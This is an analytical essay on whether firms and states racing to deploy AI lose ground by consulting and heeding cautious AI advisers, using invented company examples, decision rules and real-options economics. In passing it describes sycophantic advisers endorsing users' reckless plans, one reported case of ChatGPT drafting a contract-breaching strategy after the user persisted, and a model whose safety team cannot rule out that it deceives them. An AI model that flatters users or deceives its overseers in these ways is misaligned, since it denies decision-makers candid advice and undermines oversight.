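# The competitive cost of deliberation when firms and states race to deploy AI

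## The claim that competition punishes listening to a cautious adviser

Leaders of companies and governments now ask AI systems for advice on important decisions. An AI adviser may object to what a leader wants to do, and writers on AI disagree about whether listening carefully to it helps or hurts a leader who has rivals. Listening might lead to better decisions and, through them, more influence, or it might take so much time that less careful rivals win.

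Suppose two software companies, Arden and Brook, are ready to release the same product, an AI agent that pays small firms' bills. Arden's chief executive asks an AI adviser whether to release it. The adviser finds a few test payments that went to the wrong account for unknown reasons and recommends waiting six weeks. Arden waits, while Brook's chief executive releases the product right away without asking anyone. By the time Arden releases its product, Brook has signed up most of the firms that wanted such a tool, and few of them want to move their accounts again. Arden has lost most of the market by following the advice, even if the adviser was right about the fault.

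Consulting means asking the adviser and taking in its answer, whatever the leader does afterwards. Heeding means changing, delaying or cancelling an action because the adviser objected. Arden's chief executive did both. Arden and Brook were in a race, a contest in which arriving earlier than rivals brings a gain that later arrivals do not get in full. Firms, laboratories and states can all be in one, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) notes, and the incentive to hurry can also make them accept more risk. The prize is the gain that goes to whoever is ahead, such as most of a market for Brook or perhaps military superiority for a state. The deliberation penalty is what Arden lost to Brook by consulting and heeding instead of releasing the product at once. Nearly all of it came from heeding, since the consultation might have taken only an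 afternoon.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a harder version of the case in its note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026). The chief executive of a leading AI company tells an AI adviser that the safety team has seen worrying behaviour in a new model. The team can neither prove nor rule out that the model is deceiving them, and wants to pause. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. In the note's preferred answer, the adviser questions the rumour and offers options between stopping and carrying on, such as a 90-day pause with stated criteria for resuming, or contacting the rival chief executives directly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly produced long analyses of the strategic situation instead, and rarely questioned how the chief executive was making the decision.

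### The argument in five premises

The case against listening runs as follows.

1. Consulting takes time, and heeding an objection means giving up an action or delaying it.
2. A rival who neither consults nor heeds acts first.
3. Acting first wins something that lasts.
4. The errors of haste cost the hasty actor less than the lead is worth.
5. Winners survive, and others copy them.

If all five hold, competition selects against listening to a cautious adviser, however good the advice is. Selection here means that some ways of deciding spread because those who use them survive, grow or attract imitators.

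Leong writes in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* that reckless racing increases an actor's access to resources, while responsible actors need time to work out how to act wisely. The essay is an outline and has no data on this point. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to states. Building very capable AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so those prepared to drop safety may get there first, and officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seems worse. Such an official could fully believe a cautious adviser's warning and still go ahead.

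According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers also increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own, and they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Their accounts are useful evidence of how the pressure feels, but weaker evidence that it is as strong as they think, because a company that believes it has no choice also has an excuse to carry on.

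Each premise can fail. Premise 2 depends on the rival not consulting an adviser. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines a contest in which every side has an AI adviser it trusts and knows that the others are reflecting on the same strategic advice. If all the advisers recommend waiting and everyone follows the advice, nobody loses a lead. But each side must believe that its rivals will follow the advice, and a rival can openly consult its adviser and then ignore it.

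Premise 3 requires a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from entering a market or deploying a technology before others. If Brook's customers could switch to Arden in five minutes, Arden would lose six weeks of sales and little else.

Premise 4 depends on who pays for mistakes. In an invented example, the lead is worth $10 million to Arden. Releasing a faulty product would cost Arden $40 million in refunds and lost customers, and would cost the customers another $60 million. Six weeks of work would remove any fault. If only one in five of the adviser's objections is correct and the rest are false alarms, overriding an objection costs Arden $8 million on average. That is less than the lead is worth, so a company that heeds every objection falls behind one that ignores them all. If one in three is correct, the average cost of overriding rises to about $13 million, and Arden does better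 by heeding the objections.

Arden's calculation leaves out the customers' $60 million loss. That loss is a hazard externality, the part of the danger from an actor's haste that falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this externality from the contest for the prize. If Arden had to cover the customers' loss too, overriding even the less reliable adviser would cost it $20 million on average, twice what the lead is worth.

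Premise 5 requires many rounds of competition, because one lost market does not change how an industry makes decisions. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, doubt that there will be many rounds. They expect only a handful of leading AI companies, and change so fast that market forces may not eliminate choices that make a small or moderate difference to profit. On that view, a modest deliberation penalty could persist for years without driving any company out of business, though a large one could still do so in a single round.

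### What it would mean for candid advice

The argument matters because many people hope that AI advisers will help decision-makers avoid serious mistakes. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares these advisers to a navigation system on a ship heading down a rocky river towards a waterfall. The waterfall is an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster than people can follow, and a sound navigation system would warn the crew in time. MacAskill and Davidson likewise expect political and corporate decisions to improve if AI systems push back against reckless ideas. In one of their scenarios, a head of state asks an AI chief of staff for a plan to seize part of an allied country. A sycophantic system praises the idea and starts work, while a more candid one first raises serious problems with it.

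The difference between the two systems matters only if the head of state might change course. MacAskill and Davidson raise this objection themselves. They say that a user determined to seize power will typically ignore the AI's pushback or instruct it to behave differently. They add that when a company divides its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable, market forces and the leaders' own priorities will probably matter far more than an AI's nudges. Their main reply is that competition is less constraining than it seems. Companies with very different cultures succeed side by side, and markets put little pressure on how an AI behaves in a rare event such as a constitutional crisis, so candour in those moments may put its maker at almost no disadvantage. That reply works best for the companies that build advisers, because a leader who is asked to give up a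 lead faces a sacrifice just when the advice matters.

Competition among sellers of AI advice could also keep some objections from reaching leaders, because companies have a reason to build agreeable advisers if customers prefer them. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a language model framed its advice in favour of what people were already inclined to do.

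Leaders also ignore advice for reasons unrelated to rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that officials could already listen to impartial experts yet choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. It adds that they might follow only the AI advice they find appealing.

In a recent Delaware court case, a chief executive sought advice but did not heed its warnings. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. As the judge, Will (2026), recounts in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, a colleague warned Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could expose the company to a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which answered that the payment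 would be "difficult to cancel". When he persisted, ChatGPT supplied a strategy for the case in which no deal could be reached. Krafton followed most of it and dismissed the studio's three leaders. Will ruled that Krafton had breached the contract and reinstated the studio's chief executive. However, Kim lost to a court, and no rival was racing him. ChatGPT was also not consistently cautious.

### The opposing claim

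The opposite prediction is that competition will reward those who listen. Forethought's note on advice argues that if AI speeds up technological and other change, people may need AI advice to understand what is happening and to decide well, and those who rely on it more may be more successful and gain outsized influence. The author spent only a couple of days on the note and calls its conclusions very tentative, but the reasoning behind the prediction is as strong as that in the five premises.

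If the fault in Brook's agent is real, the agent starts sending customers' money to strangers. Brook spends the next half-year on refunds and lawsuits, and Arden arrives with a product that works, when every buyer has learned to ask about wrong payments. The two companies also make hundreds of other decisions each year, about hiring, prices, contracts and security, and few of these are races to finish first. On most of them, Arden's adviser takes an hour and sometimes prevents an expensive mistake, while Brook makes all of its mistakes. A company can withstand losing several launches by six weeks if it consistently does better on its other decisions.

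Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) observes that people's ability to gain influence has so far depended partly on having accurate beliefs, though its author is unsure how much this mattered. AI could strengthen the effect. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* expects good AI tools to help decision-makers keep pace with faster change and avoid catastrophic unforced errors. It adds that good reasoning tools make it easier to recognise and adopt better ones, so an early advantage in judgement might compound as an early lead in a market does.

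Some results on AI and performance suggest the same thing. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* reports that players of a game did better when an AI signal prompted them to slow down and think. The signal helped less with the immediate move than an outright answer did, but it also led to stronger play in the moves that followed, so later gains can make up for a pause. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 high-growth startups, in which researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI than the others and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. However, these gains came from using AI more widely, and no founder had to decide whether to obey a warning.

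The opposing claim as a whole has the same gap. A leader can rely heavily on AI advice about how to beat a rival and disregard the adviser whenever it recommends stopping, much as Kim did. Competition might therefore reward leaders for consulting AI but punish them for heeding its warnings, in which case both predictions would be partly right. A further complication in Forethought's earlier point about accurate beliefs is that, once AI can take over decisions entirely, people's own judgement could decay without reducing their influence.

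### What would decide between them

The disagreement is largely about measurable quantities. If consulting takes minutes and most objections can be met with a small change, the deliberation penalty will be slight and the opposing claim will be stronger. That claim is weaker if useful objections usually require months of delay in markets where the first arrival keeps its customers. The share of objections that are false alarms and the share of the damage that the hasty actor bears matter as much as the length of the delay. It also matters whether rivals speed up or slow down when they see someone wait, and whether losers can compete again.

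*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that there is very little evidence on how flattering AI affects people's decisions. There is not much more on candid AI. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people, some of whom served as human advisers. The others talked to ChatGPT, another person or nobody, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how they divided the money. This suggests that people can like an adviser without following its advice, at least when the sums are small and they face no competitor.

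The best evidence on business results comes from a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024). Some owners received a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp, and the others received ordinary business guides. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that it lowered results by nearly 10% for owners who had been doing badly and may have raised them by over 15% for those who had been doing well. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker owners tended to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger ones chose changes that suited their business, such as finding another source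 of power during blackouts.

This result complicates the dispute about listening, because it suggests that following advice can help or hurt depending on how well the leader tells good advice from bad. It also concerns suggestions from an old model, and judging those is different from judging an objection that would delay a launch.

None of these experiments compared how leaders in a race fared when they heeded an AI adviser's objections and when they did not. The nearest evidence comes from human advisers, from safety tests that delay a product, and from races in general, and some of it applies to AI advisers better than the rest. How a president treats a cautious aide can explain a good deal about why leaders override warnings, but it is almost no help in estimating how far a leader would fall behind by consulting an adviser that answers in seconds.

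## How long it takes to consult an AI adviser

Before the adviser's objection can affect Arden's release, the chief executive has to write a question, supply the relevant information, wait for the model to run, and read and check the answer. The adviser may also recommend further steps, such as another test or a board meeting. Most of these steps are short, and the model's running time is the easiest to measure.

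### From the question to the answer

Framing the question takes a few minutes. Supplying the context can take much longer, though the model's input capacity is rarely the limit. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 700,000 words, for one of OpenAI's newest models. Someone at Arden can hand over its test logs and contracts in minutes if they are in order, but collecting them might take days if three departments hold them in different formats.

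The price of a consultation is trivial for a company. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose Arden supplies 200,000 tokens of logs and the model produces 50,000 tokens, most of them reasoning before the answer. The consultation costs $3.60, while the lead Arden might lose is worth $10 million.

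A model's running time depends on how much effort the user asks it to make. *Anthropic*, a results page from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, gives these figures for Claude Fable 5.2. The score, minutes and cost come from a set of tests that includes programming, legal work and scientific reasoning.

| Effort setting | Score | Seconds until the answer begins | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
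|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 7 | 5.5 | $3.10 |
| Medium | 56 | 10 | 6.5 | $3.80 |
| High | 62 | 22 | 15.1 | $9.08 |
| Extra high | 62 | 51 | 24.4 | $14.83 |
| Maximum | 65 | 245 | 41.8 | $26.54 |

Moving from low to high effort adds eight points and about ten minutes, while going on to maximum effort takes another 27 minutes and adds only three points. Many of the tasks require the model to write and run software, so a single question about strategy would probably take less time. Leaders can also pay for faster answers. According to TrustList, OpenAI charges twice the standard price for a fast mode and, until the end of February 2027, three times the standard price for a faster one. Customers who can wait up to eight hours get 40% off.

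These figures leave out the time people spend reading and checking the answer. A 3,000-word answer takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, and checking it takes longer. If the adviser attributes all of Arden's misdirected payments to one cause, an engineer might need a day with the logs to confirm it. The chief executive can save that day by skipping the check, but she is then less likely to recognise a false alarm.

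Waiting for an AI system can also waste time when the user already has the answer. RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?* (2026) describes a University of Michigan study of a tool for detecting early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool often flagged patients after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, and some doctors waited for it to confirm their suspicion before acting.

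### The process that the adviser recommends

Forethought's exercise on AI advice gives some idea of what might happen after an AI adviser answers. Its author wrote four requests for advice, drafted the replies an ideal adviser would give, and compared them with replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The requests came from the chief executive considering a pause, an OpenAI executive dividing computing power between teams, a legislative aide choosing which health bills a senator should support, and a product manager who wanted to change careers.

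In the high-stakes cases, the author often wanted the adviser to ask whether the leader should involve more people, seek more information, consider more options or set up a more thorough process. For the chief executive, this meant bringing in the board and external auditors, investigating rivals' capabilities and safety incidents, and stating in advance what evidence would justify a pause.

The author rated the three systems' replies to the chief executive "fairly bad", partly because they seldom questioned the process. On computing power, the systems were too opinionated and focused too much on the details of an attached document. They did better on the other two requests. A couple of them briefly mentioned the value of a pandemic-preparedness bill that would win the senator few votes. The ratings are weak evidence about today's advisers, because one person made them all and OpenAI and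 Anthropic have released newer models since April. The drafted replies are more useful because they describe what a leader would have to do to follow careful advice.

An AI adviser closer to the note's ideal would answer as fast as current systems do, but the decision would take longer because the adviser would recommend slower steps. A board needs notice before it meets, and auditors need access to staff and records. The 90-day pause that the note offers as one option is about 3,000 times as long as Fable 5.2 takes on an average task at maximum effort. Current systems are quick to consult partly because they tend to leave out these slower steps.

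Some of the time spent consulting an AI adviser need not delay a release. Arden's chief executive is still only consulting if she calls the auditors while the release stays on schedule. Once she moves the date because the adviser objected, she is heeding its advice, and the competitive disadvantage depends on what she loses by releasing later.

The note also covers leaders who cannot wait. When the OpenAI executive says there is no time for a long process, the ideal adviser accepts this. It recommends a meaningful increase for the team working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and suggests telling the meeting that the process needs another look. The note's proposed test for questioning a leader's approach is whether the leader would be grateful for it, at the time or in hindsight.

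### Prompts to think and ready-made answers

An adviser saves a leader time when it recommends an action directly, but takes up time when it questions the leader's approach. A chess experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, the source of the game results mentioned earlier, compared the two kinds of advice. About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including amateurs and 36 titled players. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move (an "attention signal"). The players also played some games without help.

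Players who received action signals moved quickly and well at the critical moments. On the moves that followed, without the tool, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. One participant, quoted on the business school site INSEAD Knowledge, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Attention signals slowed players down and helped less at first, but players' later moves improved too. Both kinds of signal were better than no help.

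*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) suggests one reason why a correct answer can cause trouble later. A move is judged best on the assumption that the player will follow it with more strong moves. Someone who does not understand the plan may fail to carry it out and end up worse off. Arden's chief executive could have the same difficulty if the adviser told her to wait six weeks and a different fault appeared in the fifth week.

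The right kind of advice depends on the leader and the time available. Expert chess players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players needed more explicit help. Poulidis and colleagues point out that a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction. Chess suits instructions because the tool's moves were almost always right. An adviser on a product launch is less reliable, so a leader who saves time by copying its answer takes a bigger risk.

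### How much longer it takes to be surer

Statisticians can describe the trade-off between speed and accuracy exactly in a simple case. Suppose Arden's payment agent either has a serious fault or does not, the two are equally likely at first, and each day of testing brings noisy evidence. In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, Arden updates the odds after each result and stops once they favour one side strongly enough. It stops at odds of 9 to 1 if it accepts a 10% chance of error, and at 99 to 1 if it accepts a 1% chance. No other test with the same error rates finishes sooner on average.

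With the same error rate *e* in both directions, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, give the average time as

average time = ½ × (1 − 2*e*) × ln((1 − *e*)/*e*).

The logarithm is how far the evidence has to move from even odds before Arden stops. The evidence reaches the correct stopping point with probability 1 − *e* and the wrong one with probability *e*, so its average net movement is 1 − 2*e* times that distance. The average time is this net movement divided by the speed at which evidence accumulates, which is 2 in the paper's units.

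The formula gives 0.88 for an error rate of 10% and 2.25 for 1%, so reaching 1% takes about 2.6 times as long as reaching 10%. If Arden needs two weeks to reach 10%, it needs about five weeks to reach 1% and nearly eight to reach 0.1%. Each further tenfold cut adds less than three weeks.

Better evidence shortens the test, because the time required falls with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. If the adviser suggests a test that doubles this ratio, Arden can reach an error rate of 1% in nine days, less time than it previously needed to reach 10%. Consulting would then make Arden both faster and more accurate. Models can also improve in speed and accuracy together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

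Arden might reasonably worry more about releasing a faulty agent than about holding back a sound one, and so accept only a 1% chance of the first error but a 10% chance of the second. By the formulas that Doerks and colleagues give for unequal error rates, Arden would take about two and a half weeks on average to detect a faulty agent and more than four to clear a sound one, so the extra caution would mostly delay sound agents.

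A pause that ends when the evidence is clear is shorter, on average, than one of fixed length. It is 46% shorter at an error rate of 10% and 58% shorter at 1%, although an unlucky test can run longer than the fixed pause. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, apply the same idea to language models. A common way to get a more reliable answer is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent reply. By stopping once one reply had enough support, they cut the average number of attempts from 16 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original accuracy.

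The formula assumes that fresh evidence keeps arriving. Asking an adviser the same question ten times gives a better idea of its usual answer, but no new information about where the payments went. More time also helps little when the evidence is very poor. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes a standard model of repeated choices in which people do best by deciding quickly when the evidence is either very clear or worthless, and by taking longer when it is in between. The safety team in Forethought's scenario may have nearly worthless evidence, since its tests can neither establish nor rule out deception, so another month of the same tests might achieve little. The team wants to wait for better interpretability tools, which help researchers see what is happening inside a model and could improve the evidence.

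### From microseconds to months

Whether a consultation is slow depends on the pace of the decision. Some of the fastest races are in share trading. When a price changes in one market, offers based on the old price remain in others for an instant, and trading firms race to take them before their owners can cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. The messages included failed orders, so the researchers could see the losers as well as the winners.

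Trading firms raced each other 537 times a day over the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Most often, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. An average race was worth only about £2, but together they cost investors roughly £5 for every £100,000 traded. The researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

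Fable 5.2's seven-second wait at low effort is about a million times as long as the winning margin, so no trader could consult it during a race. A trading firm could still consult it while writing the program that will place the orders, when an hour's delay would do little harm. Speed does not guarantee a profit, since about a fifth of the races were losing money one second later.

Deciding whether to release an AI model takes much longer, though competition may have shortened the process. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*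 (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the testing and reported that the tests had also become less thorough. When the online publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly what such a cut could mean. If six months of testing brought the chance of error down to 1%, a single week, with evidence arriving at the same rate, would leave it at about 35%, not much better than a coin toss. Keeping it at 1% would require tests about five times as sharp. Better tests could in principle justify a shorter schedule, but the testers' complaints suggest that OpenAI had not simply become more efficient.

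TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026 and its release date as 17 November. OpenAI therefore had at most six months to finish training the model, test it and prepare the release, while GPT-4 reportedly had six months for testing alone. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra could have taken anywhere from days to months.

Even a week of testing takes about 240 times as long as an average Fable 5.2 task at maximum effort. A company with time for any testing also has time to ask an AI adviser about the results, though it may not have time for the further tests the adviser recommends.

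## What it costs to follow the adviser's objection

Arden's chief executive can act on the adviser's objection by delaying the release, redesigning the product, releasing it to fewer customers or cancelling it. A delay leaves the product unchanged, but Arden loses six weeks of sales and any customers who sign up with Brook and never switch. Arden still has to pay salaries and server bills in the meantime.

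A redesign may be quicker. Arden could have its agent prepare each payment and ask a person to approve it, which might take a week to build. But many firms want the agent so that nobody has to look at the payments, and Arden would lose those customers for as long as it kept the design. A narrower release, say to 200 firms or only for payments under $500, gives up most of the early sales, but it keeps Arden in the market and lets it see how the agent handles real bills. Cancellation gives up all the profit the product would have earned, although it frees the engineers for other work. The money Arden has already spent is gone either way, so it should not affect the choice.

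AI companies have taken some of these steps on their own judgement. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees towards safety work, so caution can take up staff as well as time. CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

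Following an adviser's objection usually costs far more than asking for advice, as Arden's $3.60 consultation and $10 million lead illustrate. The gap widens with the stakes because a week's delay costs far more for a billion-dollar product than for a million-dollar one, while the adviser's answer takes little longer.

### When an objection is worth heeding

A leader who wants the highest expected profit should heed an objection if

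*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of a serious flaw given that the adviser has objected, *L* is the loss that the flaw would cause, and *C* is the cost of heeding. The rule assumes that heeding removes the flaw. If six weeks of work would remove it only half the time, the left-hand side is half as large.

Suppose Arden's next product is an agent that runs payrolls. One in ten products of this kind has a serious flaw, which would cost Arden $100 million. The adviser objects to 80% of flawed products and 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such products, it would object to 80 of the 100 flawed ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Since 80 of those 260 objections are correct, a product the adviser objects to has a 31% chance of being flawed. Arden should therefore accept a delay that costs up to about $31 million, even though more than two-thirds of the objections are false alarms.

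A rival can reverse this decision even though the evidence stays the same. If Brook's upcoming release of its own payroll agent raises Arden's cost of delay to $40 million, Arden makes more money on average by ignoring the warning, even if it takes the warning seriously.

The limit also depends on who bears the harm. If half of the $100 million falls on outsiders, such as workers who miss a month's pay, Arden's limit drops to about $15 million. Arden would then refuse a delay costing $20 million, even though it would prevent $31 million of expected harm. Bankruptcy lowers the limit in a similar way, because the owners of a company worth $50 million cannot lose more than that. They have no financial reason to spend more than about $15 million to avoid a 31% chance of a larger loss.

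Reducing false alarms can increase the adviser's influence more than catching more flaws. If the adviser objected to only 5% of sound products, 64% of its objections would be correct, and Arden should heed them even when a delay costs $40 million. If it caught every flaw but still objected to 20% of sound products, only 36% of its objections would be correct, which is not enough to justify that delay. Making the adviser more cautious can even reduce its influence. If it caught 95% of flaws but objected to 40% of sound products, only 21% of its objections would be correct, and a company facing a $25 million delay should override them.

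Arden may struggle to learn how often its adviser is wrong. If it delays and its engineers find nothing, the objection may have been a false alarm, or the engineers may have missed a flaw. Arden would get a clearer answer by ignoring a series of objections, but it would lose $100 million each time the adviser was right.

Arden can also use the rule to choose how to heed an objection. The table gives invented costs for each response, before Brook's release raises them. It assumes that the harm from a flaw is proportional to the number of customers.

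| Response | Cost of the response | Expected loss from the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $0 | $31 million | $31 million |
| Delay and remove any flaw | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Release to a tenth of customers, then fix any flaw | $12 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Redesign so that a person approves each payroll | $25 million | $0 | $25 million |
| Cancel | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |

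The narrower release is the cheapest option. If Brook's arrival doubles the cost of both the delay and the narrower release, the delay costs $40 million and is no longer worth it, but the narrower release costs $27 million in total, which is still less than releasing to everyone. An adviser that can suggest only waiting will therefore be overruled in some cases where a more inventive adviser would be heeded.

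Even free advice has no value if it cannot change what the leader does. Suppose Arden's only alternative to releasing the payroll agent is a delay that costs $20 million. Without an adviser, Arden would release every such product and lose an average of $10 million per product to flaws. If it heeds every objection, it spends an average of $5.2 million on delays and loses $2 million to flaws the adviser misses, so the advice saves it $2.8 million per product.

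The adviser can save Arden money only when a delay costs between $2.7 million and $31 million. The saving is largest, at $5.4 million per product, when a delay costs $10 million. If a delay costs $40 million, Arden releases the product whatever the adviser says, so the advice saves nothing. The advice also saves nothing if a delay costs only $2 million, because Arden then does better by delaying every product. Even a product the adviser doesn't object to has a 2.7% chance of a flaw, and therefore an expected loss of $2.7 million if released. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that information is not worth buying if it costs more than its expected value.

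### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Delay can be worthwhile even if Arden has nothing to fix yet, provided that it is uncertain now, will know more later and cannot undo a release. Economists first worked this out for decisions about nature, in papers including Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The benefit is called "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

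Fisher and Hanemann describe the idea with a model of two periods. Suppose that the owner of a wild valley can develop it now or wait. Developing now brings a known benefit in the first period. In the second period, development turns out to be either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can restore the valley. If the owner waits and learns which it will be, she can develop the valley only in the good case. She gives up the first-period benefit but avoids the loss in the bad case, so she should wait if

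probability of the bad case × loss in the bad case > benefit of starting now.

This has the same form as the rule for heeding an objection, with the benefit of starting now as the loss from delay. A planner who looks only at the average outcome and forgets that new information will arrive understates the case for waiting. But Fisher and Hanemann stress that irreversibility alone is no reason to refuse. If starting now brings enough benefit, the owner should develop the valley.

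*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to build a factory for $800, which it cannot recover. The factory would make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income from building now is worth $1,100, so the expected profit is $300. If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen. The factory is then worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. Halving this for the even chance and discounting it by one year gives $386. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now, even though the firm misses a year's sales.

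If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales it would miss by waiting matter more than the chance to avoid a mistake. Building now therefore makes sense only if the factory's expected income is more than about 1.7 times its cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Similarly, in some simulations in a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Pindyck, the price that justified an irreversible investment was two to three times the price that justified a reversible one.

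Some AI releases are much harder to undo than others. Arden can switch off its payment agent within minutes, though it may never recover money already sent to strangers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. The same doubt about safety therefore justifies a longer wait before publishing weights than before offering a model the company can withdraw.

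Waiting is less useful when a company can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development. How much development is justified depends on how quickly the information arrives. If a few wells are enough, the company need not build a whole oilfield. Similarly, a narrower release makes sense for Arden if rare payroll errors appear only with real customers. But if a laboratory test could find the same errors, Arden can learn without exposing anyone to them. Fisher and Hanemann thought research could often be done separately from development in environmental decisions.

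### How rivals erode the value of waiting

The firm in Pindyck's example has no competitors, but he notes that a firm may have to invest quickly if a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one. Suppose his example is changed so that building now keeps every rival out, but a firm that waits may lose the whole market during the year. Waiting is worth $386 if no rival arrives and nothing if one does, so the firm should build now if the chance that a rival arrives exceeds 22%.

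The calculation takes the rival's behaviour as given, although the rival is deciding when to invest too. In 2002 the economist Steven Grenadier analysed this situation as an option exercise game, in which each firm chooses when to invest while allowing for the others' plans. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, explains how competition affects the decision. Several firms sell the same product and can add capacity in small steps, while demand rises and falls unpredictably. New capacity lowers the price of everything a firm already sells, which gives it a reason to hold back. A monopolist bears the whole of this loss, but a firm with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth of it and leaves the rest to its rivals. The price at which a firm invests is

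break-even price ÷ (1 − γ*s*),

where *s* is the firm's share of the market and γ is the percentage by which the price falls when total capacity grows by 1%. If γ is 0.5, a monopolist waits until the price is twice the break-even level. Two equal firms wait until it is a third above that level, and ten equal firms until it is about 5% above. With enough rivals, firms invest almost as soon as they expect to cover their costs, and the option to wait is worth very little.

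Other economists have criticised this result from both directions. Back and Paulsen (2009) argue in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* that Grenadier understated the effect of competition. In his model, each firm commits at the start to a plan that it follows even if a rival invests early. If firms can react, one of them can invest slightly sooner and take the others' growth opportunities, so the original plans are no longer best. Back and Paulsen found an outcome in which the option to delay has no value, even with only a few firms.

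Steg (2024), in *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, calls this outcome a "preemption trap" and shows that firms can avoid it. The trap arises when both firms invest whenever the price reaches a fixed level. Investing early then has no effect on later opportunities, so neither firm has a reason to hold back. In Steg's alternative, the price at which both firms invest falls as the larger firm grows. A firm that invests too much brings forward its rival's next investment and reduces its own future profits. Each firm can therefore wait for a profitable moment without an explicit agreement, although more aggressive versions of the strategy leave less to gain from waiting.

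Novy-Marx argues that a large firm usually cannot shut a smaller one out of a growing market by building early, because the smaller firm also builds ahead to protect its future share. Early investment can still be profitable where a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If Brook gains only a few weeks of sales, Arden can compete for the next group of customers, but catching up is much harder if every supplier connects its accounts to Brook's agent.

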